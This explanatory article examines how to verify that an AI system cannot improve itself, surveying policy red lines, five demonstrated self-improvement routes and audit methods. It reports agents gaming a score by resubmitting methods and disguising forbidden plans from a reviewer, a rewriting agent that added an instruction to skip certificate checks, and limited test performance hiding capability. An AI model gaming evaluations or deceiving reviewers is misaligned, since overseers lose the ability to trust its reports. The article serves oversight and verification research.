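# Operationally verifying that an AI system cannot improve itself

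## The claim that a system cannot improve itself

An artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself when it produces a lasting change that makes it or its successor more capable. This self-improvement is recursive when the improved system is also better at making further improvements. The idea goes back to the 1960s and long seemed remote. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that recursive self-improvement has become plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently for long periods, and adds that AI companies are starting to pursue it.

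*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) records that many AI companies list autonomous AI improvement as a risk in their safety policies, and that government bodies in Britain and the United States test for related abilities. Such policies need a way to tell which systems have the ability. One working example is enough to show that a system has it, but showing that a system lacks it is harder, because a system that failed in one setting may succeed with more time, better tools or different instructions. An inability claim is the claim that a stated system, with stated resources and permissions, cannot improve itself by more than a stated amount.

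### What an AI system consists of

Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets the weights by running the model on examples, measuring how far its output is from the target, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this a huge number of times. Post-training is further training that turns a general text predictor into something that follows instructions and solves problems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one common method, in which developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, then make the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Companies normally freeze the weights before release,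 so conversations with users don't change them.

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. *SIA* (2026), a paper on a self-improving system, lists typical parts: the standing instructions, the code that passes requests to tools, the rules for retrying after a failure, and the code that extracts the final answer. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to pursue a goal over many steps. A coding agent, for example, drafts a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the draft. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A better workshop lets the same hands do more, but it doesn't make them more dexterous.

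An agent that fixes a mistake in its own draft has not improved itself in the sense used here, because nothing carries over to the next task. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a task-local correction and distinguish it from a persistent change, which alters something the system keeps, such as its weights, prompts, memory or code. They also single out changes to the improver, the part of a system that proposes and makes changes, and changes to the evaluator, which decides which changes to keep. A persistent change may not improve the system, since an agent can fill its memory with bad advice, so a log of changes is no evidence that the system got better.

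### Where the demand comes from

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

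Many later writers have questioned that adverb. Yudkowsky explains the gap in the argument by comparing self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it produces fewer. A machine might likewise improve itself, but each improvement might lead only to a smaller one, so that the total gain is small. Yudkowsky treated the size of these returns as an open problem. A system can therefore be capable of self-improvement without being capable of an intelligence explosion, and showing that it cannot improve itself is harder than showing that it cannot cause an explosion.

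The demand that AI systems be unable to improve themselves comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed a list of "red lines". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a system that builds a better successor crosses it even without changing itself.

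The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the same series, specifies that developers must show this to their own country's authorities.

Two demands from July 2026 concern control over AI development and do not require that a system be incapable of anything. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and Thinking Machines signed a letter calling for a way to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.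 A developer could meet the laureates' condition with a fully capable system and a reliable off switch, whereas the Beijing red line concerns what the system is able to do without human approval and help.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says an AI system "does not improve itself" may mean that it cannot, that it has no access to the means, that it is not allowed to, or that it has not done so. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

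Complete logs would show whether a system has improved itself. Reading the rules shows whether it is allowed to, but the system or its users may break them. The system may also lack access to what it would need, such as its own weights or computers on which to train a successor. An inspector can check this without knowing how skilled the system is, but the finding no longer holds once someone provides access. Only the fourth claim, that the system cannot improve itself even when it has the means, is about its skill. Testing that claim requires giving the system the means and trying hard to make it succeed.

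A case from June 2026 shows how test results can understate a system's abilities. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the safety documentation for Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the company disclosed that it had deliberately limited Claude's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. An outside tester who gave the released model such a task and saw poor work might have concluded that it lacked the skill. Anthropic said it set the limit because recent models can speed up their own development.

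The Beijing red line combines several of these claims. "Able to" concerns ability and "approval" concerns permission, but developers must show that systems "will not" cross the line, which is a prediction about conduct. A developer could try to show this with evidence of low skill, tight access controls, or both.

### Three meanings of "self"

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a model with frozen weights is working for the company that made it. It writes a testing tool that its scaffold will load from then on, and it fixes a fault in the code that will train the next model. If the system is only the weights, it has not improved itself. If the system is the model with its scaffold, it has improved itself, provided the tool helps on later tasks. If the system is the company's whole development process, the fix also counts as self-improvement, provided it makes the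 next model better.

Regulators might prefer to check only the weights, since a change in them is easy to define. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that such a check is incomplete. For example, an agent can write a script that runs tests in isolation and reuse it in later rounds, which lets it attempt repairs it previously could not check. Their wider claim, that rewriting the scaffold can keep extending what a frozen model achieves, is a hypothesis. They describe an experiment to test it, which would hold the model fixed and add scaffold abilities one at a time, but they did not run it. *SIA* offers some evidence that such gains are limited. It describes a recurring finding in work on scaffolds that the edits mostly tidy up the software, such as how it reads answers or retries after errors, and rarely yield reasoning that the underlying model could not have produced with some prompt.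 Freezing the model therefore doesn't prove that the system cannot improve, though the remaining room for improvement may be modest.

Most people who discuss recursive self-improvement now have the broadest "self" in mind. Conitzer defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing a better system, which designs a better one in turn. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "easy" when AI researchers replace human AI researchers, and "hard" when an AI rebuilds itself in a more efficient form while keeping its memories and goals. A developer could truthfully deny the hard kind while being well advanced on the easy kind.

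Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the whole idea, also asks what the "self" is, and answers that it depends on which human judgments a machine can replace. Models have become very good at writing code, where answers can be checked. Salvaggio argues that this does not show they can choose a research question or recognise that an approach has failed. If that is right, a model can do most of the labour in a company's development process while people still direct it. That limit would apply to the model's present skills, and a later model might not have it.

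### The objection that it already happens

Laboratories already use AI to write code, judge outputs and prepare training data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts that leading companies use their best models to help build better ones. Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of its production code as of May 2026. The Beijing red line therefore forbids ordinary practice if self-improvement is defined loosely, but only something that no company admits to doing if it is defined strictly. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that companies disagree on the definition, with some counting any AI contribution to improving models and others only a fully autonomous process.

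Human approval may be a weak criterion for deciding that a system cannot improve itself. An engineer who accepts all fifty changes proposed in a day has explicitly approved each one but slowed the work by only a few minutes. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments at people's direction. Toner and colleagues expect oversight to decrease further as automation grows, because research will produce fewer outputs that people can read, there will be less time for review, and competition will push companies to hurry.

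Approval is still a useful check when reviewers understand what they approve and sometimes refuse. Its effect in a given company can be measured by running the same system once with its real reviewers and once with automatic acceptance, then comparing the results. If the gains are equal, the reviewers did not limit the improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue, which is a larger role than simply giving approval.

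The definition in *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, requires that a system be able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable", and that it then use the improved version to make further improvements. Routine development with AI tools falls outside this definition as long as the gains do not feed back in that way. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks both how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute expects the change to accumulate across models, tools and the software that connects them, without a single breakthrough. The definition does not quantify "meaningfully", and a gradual process will not provide a clear threshold. The institute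 also acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

### A testable form of the claim

An inability claim becomes testable once it names its conditions: *for system S with permissions P, budget B and period T, no permitted course of action raises the expected score on test set E by more than d, with confidence 1 − a.* In symbols, for every course of action π that P, B and T leave open,

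score on E (S after π) − score on E (S) ≤ d.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The exact system, and whether its successors count | One named model with its coding scaffold, successors included |
| P | What the system can in fact reach and change, including help from people | May edit its scaffold, cannot reach its weights; a person accepts every change |
| B | Computing power and money | 1,000 hours on one AI chip |
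| T | Time allowed | 30 days |
| E | The tasks that measure ability | 500 programming tasks |
| d | The largest gain that the claim tolerates | 2 percentage points |
| 1 − a | How reliable the verdict must be | 95%: the procedure would wrongly clear at most 5 in 100 systems that break the limit |

The expected score is an average over many runs, because the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. P includes only enforced limits, since a rule that the system could break does not reduce the set of actions open to it. Chen and colleagues add conditions on E that apply to any claim about gains. The tasks should be held out, so that nobody used them to develop or select the system. The grader should not share the errors of whatever judged the changes during development. The system should also get the same budget for answering before and after the changes, since otherwise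 a system that merely spends longer on each question will look improved.

The verdict depends on the conditions, as in the case of a program that resembles a pocket calculator. The program is asked to multiply two numbers from 1 to 100, so there are 10,000 possible questions. During a test it can only look up answers in a stored table, which holds 2,000 of them, so it scores 20% on average. Between tests it can work out one missing answer per second by repeated addition. It could also spend 200 seconds writing itself a general multiplication routine, which would let it answer every question. Let d be 5 percentage points and T one day.

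| Permissions (P) | Budget (B) | Largest possible gain | "Cannot improve itself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the table only | Any | 0 points | True |
| Add to the table | 300 seconds | 3 points | True |
| Add to the table | 3,000 seconds | 30 points | False |
| Add to the table and edit its own code | 300 seconds | 80 points | False |

The program and its skills are the same in every row. In the first row, it could work out the missing answers but has nowhere to store them. A certificate based on that row would be worthless as soon as someone made the table writable. Only the budget differs between the second and third rows.

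The choice of E can also mislead. If the program could see a 100-question test in advance, it could store the missing answers in about 80 seconds and then score 100%. The tester would record a gain of 80 points, although the program's score over all 10,000 questions would have risen by less than one point.

The hardest part of the formula to satisfy is "no permitted course of action". In the last row, suppose the tester never thinks of the multiplication routine. The tester lets the program fill its table for 300 seconds, measures a gain of 3 points and certifies that the program cannot improve itself. More test questions and repetitions would narrow the statistical error around those 3 points, but they would not reveal the other 77 points the program could gain with the multiplication routine.

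## Five routes to self-improvement, shown in working systems

A tester can rule out only the routes to self-improvement they have thought of, so it helps to know which ones have already worked. AI systems have improved themselves or their successors in at least five ways: by writing training data, editing their scaffold, storing skills and memories, doing machine-learning research, and changing their own weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a cycle of self-improvement into four steps: finding a weakness, proposing a change, testing it, and putting it into effect. The five routes share these steps but change different things, so they need different permissions and leave different traces.

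### Writing training data

Language models solve harder problems after training on worked solutions, but such solutions are slow and expensive for people to write. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write them instead. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and from 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in a collection called CommonsenseQA. Each round had four steps:

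1. The model saw ten worked examples, then wrote a line of reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program compared the answers with the correct ones and kept only the reasoning that had led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program supplied the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. This reasoning joined the training set with the hint removed.
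4. The researchers trained the original GPT-J on the resulting set, and the trained model wrote the solutions for the next round.

Without the third step the gains eventually stop, because the model gets nothing to learn from on questions that it fails.

On questions outside the training set, GPT-J answered 36.6% correctly when it was only shown worked examples and 72.5% after STaR. Training it on the correct answers alone, without reasoning, gave 60.0%. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, reached 73.0% when trained the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 3.1% to 10.7%.

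People supplied the questions, the correct answers and the ten examples. The only check on the model's reasoning was whether it led to the correct answer. A guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning passes this check. Zelikman and colleagues found some reasoning that was on topic but gave no argument for the answer. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. It failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition, so a test on GPT-2 alone would not have shown whether the method works with GPT-J.

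The change lasts because it is in the weights. An inspector could find it by comparing the weights before and after, and could read the generated training set if someone kept it. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes methods that retrain the original model in every round, as STaR did, from methods that continue training the latest one. With the first kind, the inspector needs only the original weights and the last training set to repeat the final step and check whether a similar model comes out. With the second, the inspector needs the data from every round.

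Later versions often draw several answers per question and skip the hint. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its baseline, warns that rewarding accuracy alone often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The later versions inherit this weakness, and an accuracy score doesn't reveal it. Training a model on its own output over many rounds can also degrade it.

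In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents design training methods to correct the faults of small open models, but forbade the agents to copy answers from any stronger model. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 74% took this route, training the small model on text it had generated itself. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, 98% trained the model on those of its own answers that did not give in to the user.

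### Editing the scaffold

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) used trials instead. The first version was a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose weights stayed fixed. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

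The researchers ran 80 rounds. In each, a program outside the agent picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed one new feature, and edited its own code to add it. The new agent then attempted 10 programming tasks and, if it could still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents attempted 200 in total. Every agent that ran and could still edit code entered the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents helped, since the line of descent that led to the best agent includes two drops in score.

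The agents' changes were ordinary software engineering. One change let the agent view part of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the original tool could only show or overwrite the whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and use a model to choose the best solution.

The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains bugs to fix in real Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming tasks in several languages. They also tested the finished agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

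| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after a run on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agents with o3-mini, an OpenAI model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after a run on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after a run on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a run on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

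The first figure somewhat overstates the method's gain, because the tasks used to measure the best agent were also used in selecting it. The last two rows avoid this problem, since neither run had used the other's benchmark. One shows a large gain and the other a gain of only 4.5 points. The comparison may also not meet Chen, Zhu and Zheng's requirement of equal budgets, since the best agent tries a task several times.

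Despite those reservations, the experiment shows that a system can gain a lasting ability while its weights stay the same. The new code kept working after the researchers replaced the underlying model. People supplied the starting agent, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Whether the agents also became better at improving agents is a separate question.

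Inspection would have been easy in this case because the archive holds every version with its parent and score. Other systems leave fewer records. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which modifies itself by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. Such a change need not appear in any file, so an inspector who compared only the files on disk could miss it. It also disappears when the program stops, unless the agent saves it. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own tools during a job. Those revisions count as self-improvement in the sense used here only if the tools remain available in later jobs.

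Harmful edits persist just as well as useful ones. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another agent and its own rewriting procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that involved websites with improper security certificates. In response, the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect a program from connecting to an impostor. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

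### Creating tools, skills and memory

An agent can also improve without changing its own code, by adding to a store that it consults later. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, built for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers could only query over the internet, so they could not alter its weights.

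GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the items the agent had, such as making a stone shovel. The software then retrieved the five most relevant programs from a library, and GPT-4 wrote a new program that could build on them. The game ran the program and returned any error messages, and GPT-4 revised the code for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the software added the program to the library with a description for later use.

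Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. To isolate the effect of the library, the researchers also started the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each, with a limit of 50 rounds.

| Task in a new world | Rounds with the library | Rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (succeeded in 2 of 3 attempts) |
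| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The size of the gain depends on the measure. The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, so a tester who counted only successes would have seen almost no improvement, even though the library cut the number of rounds by between a fifth and a half. Both estimates are rough because the agent made only three attempts at each task. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's programs.

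People supplied the overall goal, the written instructions and a software interface that turned commands such as "mine this block" into movements. The trace is unusually readable because it is a growing list of short programs with names like "craftStoneShovel".

Recent systems do the same for office work and research tasks. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) keeps three separate stores. The first holds complete records of the agent's attempts, which nothing in the system can alter. The second is a wiki, a set of linked pages about recurring mistakes and successful strategies. The third holds the skills, folders of instructions that the agent receives with every task.

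In each round, the agent attempts a set of training tasks with its current skills. One model reads a sample of the records and updates the wiki. Another uses the wiki and the records to write a new skill or edit an existing one. The agent then attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the revised skills, and the software keeps the revision only if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise it restores the previous skills. The wiki keeps everything, including notes on rejected ideas. An inspector should therefore not assume that a rollback returns the system to its earlier state, because the next proposal can draw on the notes on the failed one.

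Tang and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of tasks, including spreadsheets, web search and mathematics, and averaged the results of three full runs. Average performance rose by 12.3% for the Qwen model with 4 billion weights, 17.5% for the one with 9 billion and 23.9% for the one with 27 billion. The 9-billion model with skills scored 47.4% on average, compared with 39.4% for the 27-billion model without them.

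Skills also transfer between models. On a set of simulated household tasks, the 9-billion model scored 63.4% with skills from its own runs and 70.2% with skills that the 27-billion model had developed. A test might correctly find that a small model cannot write good skills for itself, yet the model would still improve if someone gave it a better library. A claim that a system cannot improve itself therefore needs to specify whether the system can receive skills from elsewhere.

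People still provided the tasks, the correct answers and the scoring, and the scoring could stop the loop too early. On the household tasks, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash solved every validation task before developing any skills, so the software stopped the loop. The model scored 85.9% on the final test tasks, so it still had room to improve, but its validation score could not go any higher.

In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), updating a skill library more often helped some models and hurt others. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less when it updated its library after every task than when it updated more selectively. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to store only reusable discoveries from successful work. These libraries improved agents with frozen weights on two demanding programming benchmarks.

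### Automating machine-learning research

The routes so far improve the agent that does the work. An AI system can also improve the process that produces its successor, for example by making training cheaper or inventing a better training method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that did this at industrial scale.

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people give AlphaEvolve instructions for the task, a first version of the code, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve then draws earlier programs from a database and prompts Gemini models to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, adds the best correct ones to the database, and repeats the process. The database keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

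Google put several of the results into service:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. It had already run for more than a year by May 2025.
- A better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication made that operation 23% faster in Gemini's software and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A simplified circuit went into the design of a coming generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

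AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the second result shortened the training of its own successors. The effect is small, because a 1% saving in time allows only about 1% more training on the same machines, and the next model becomes more capable only if the company uses the saved time for that extra training. The saving in expert labour may matter more, because Google DeepMind reports that optimising such an operation used to take specialists weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

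A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a cache (a store of frequently used data), a task that had previously taken people months. Other companies now use it, including the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models with it.

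AlphaEvolve produces programs that people can read, and an inspector could trace them through the company's code history. But the inspector would need to know where to look, because the gains appear outside the model that proposed them, in a scheduling rule, a mathematical routine or a chip. A company cannot quickly undo a change to a chip, since the circuit remains in every chip already made.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner automated more of machine-learning research than just optimising code with a clear score. Their agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same loop. An agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote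 the code. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and all the agents could see the result before their next attempt.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours on an idea of their own. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

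A second comparison gives more direct evidence on whether such systems need human help. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and another 30 in which they chose their own direction. People were still needed to choose the faults, assemble and check the benchmarks, and set the rules. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to new tests.

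These experiments changed models other than the one doing the research. In a further trial that came closer to self-improvement, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model from the same company, before it had received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not alter the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full process, scored 72%.

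The researchers in this trial sought to improve behaviour rather than capability, so it is not self-improvement as defined here. It does show a model doing skilled work to train a stronger one, with people supplying the target and the means. Whether the same loop would raise general ability as effectively is untested, and many abilities are harder to score than these faults.

For each method, the agents left a description, fixed before any result came in, as well as the code, the scores and a record of their reasoning. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, some for more than one reason. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One agent planned to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Because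 descriptions can be misleading, an inspector has to compare them with the code. The final reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and might share their blind spots.

### Changing weights

In STaR, people decided how to turn the model's answers into training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets the model make some of those decisions. The model writes a "self-edit" and learns from it, like a student who rewrites a textbook chapter as notes and studies them. A self-edit can contain training examples, settings for the training process, or both.

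SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A standard program trains the model on the self-edit, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The researchers sample several for each passage, identify the one that led to the best answers, and train the model to write more like it.

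The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. They ran two rounds of the outer loop, with 50 passages in each.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
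| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model gained little from training on the passage itself but improved after training on its own notes. After two rounds of practice, its notes were at least as useful to it as those of GPT-4.1. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 500 needed for both rounds one after another would take roughly four to six hours.

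A second experiment used visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. For each self-edit, the model chose from options that people had prepared, including ways to rotate, flip or resize the examples and settings such as the speed of learning. With no training on the examples, the model solved none of the test puzzles. Self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% after it. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that could be solved with a good choice of settings. The model still did worse than human experts, whose settings solved all eight.

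The changes lasted for different lengths of time in the two experiments. In the puzzle experiment, each update served a single puzzle, and only the model's improved skill at choosing settings remained. In the passage experiment, the facts stayed in the weights, but the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the researchers fed it new ones. A tester who measured only the latest passage would have recorded steady improvement and missed this decline.

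People supplied the passages, the questions and answers, and the program that ran the training. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, so people would not need to supply them. People also chose the limits on what a self-edit may contain. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any procedure that a system writes to make its future version perform better. That definition includes code that collects data or rewrites the scaffold, but both that study and SEAL restrict the model to training data and settings.

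An inspector with access to the weights can easily detect a change, because a short digital fingerprint calculated from the file will differ if even one number has changed. To find out what the model learned, the inspector must read the self-edits, which are ordinary text, or test the model again.

### What each route needs and leaves behind

The table gives the least permission that each route requires. Routes can also combine.

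| Route | Permission the system needs | Trace an inspector could find | Do frozen weights block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training data | Someone or something trains a model on its output | Generated examples, training logs, changed weights | Yes for the system itself, but the data can still train a successor |
| Editing the scaffold | Write access to its own code, and a way to run the new version | Changed files and version history; possibly nothing on disk if it alters a running program | No |
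| Creating tools, skills and memory | Storage that lasts from one task to the next | New or edited programs, instructions and notes | No |
| Automating machine-learning research | Computing power for experiments, and someone or something that adopts the results | Experiment records, code, new models, chip designs | No, since the researcher's own weights need not change |
| Changing weights | The ability to start training on its own weights | Self-edits, training logs, changed weights | Yes |

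A promise to keep a model's weights fixed therefore closes only two of the five routes for that model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved without changing the fingerprint of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company that holds the weights may not be involved, either. Outside customers of OpenAI and Anthropic built Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they improved these agents without access to the weights.

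The promise also has to specify which weights it covers. Claude Sonnet 5 could work on training Opus 4.8 while its own weights stayed the same. Zweiger and colleagues likewise note that one model could write the self-edits and another could learn from them, in which case freezing the first would not prevent changes in the second. A rule against self-improvement that aims to cover successors, as the Beijing red line does, would also have to freeze the models in development, which means halting their training.

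Even a complete freeze may only postpone a change in the weights. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots, points out that a program that passes its checks can stay in a skill library or become training material for the model. An agent could fill its library for months while its weights stay frozen, and the first training run after the freeze could use all of it.

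## Experiments that separate a better system from a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine ended its runs with a much better coding agent, but its scores don't show whether that agent was also better at improving agents. A fixed improver can raise a system's score round after round, so a higher final score is compatible with recursive self-improvement but doesn't show that it happened.

Faster progress doesn't show that a system has become a better improver. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a recursive gain as a successor's ability to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress can speed up without such a gain if more people and machines join the effort, even while each improvement takes more work than the last.

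### Five claims and the evidence for each

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues separate five claims that papers on self-improving systems make. They define an audit as a measurement that was not used to choose the changes to the system.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets for answering |
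| Accumulation | Gains build up over the rounds | An audit after each round, always on the same tasks |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when run again | Audits of two or more independent runs of the whole loop |
| Better improver | The later improver produces better successors than the earlier one | A swap test: both improvers work on the same starting system with the same budget, and an audit compares the results |
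| Compounding | The improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

A loop can deliver a better product, accumulation and repeatability even if its improver never changes. Only the last two rows concern recursion. The claims also don't build on each other in a fixed order, because a later improver can beat an earlier one even if the run that produced it went badly.

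### How often researchers run these tests

To see how well the evidence matches the claims, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that mention recursive self-improvement in their title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026. Of these, 114 report running a self-improvement loop and evaluating the result, and 90 of the 114 describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

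Among those 90 studies, 60% tested the product on tasks that were not used in any selection. Only 37% compared the loop with another use of the same budget, such as a longer search with the original system, and only 22% audited two or more reruns of the loop.

The evidence was thinnest for better improvers. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and the new method did better in 22 of these. But only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget. Another 7 compared runs in which the improver could and could not change. That design shows whether letting the improver change helps overall, but it doesn't isolate the improver's skill, because the two runs soon work on different systems.

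An AI assistant did the first round of classification and made many mistakes. A human classified a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the studies that called their systems recursive had tested on unused tasks and 14% had audited reruns. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high, but reruns are scarce. The count of 4 in 26 comes from a separate check by an independent coder.

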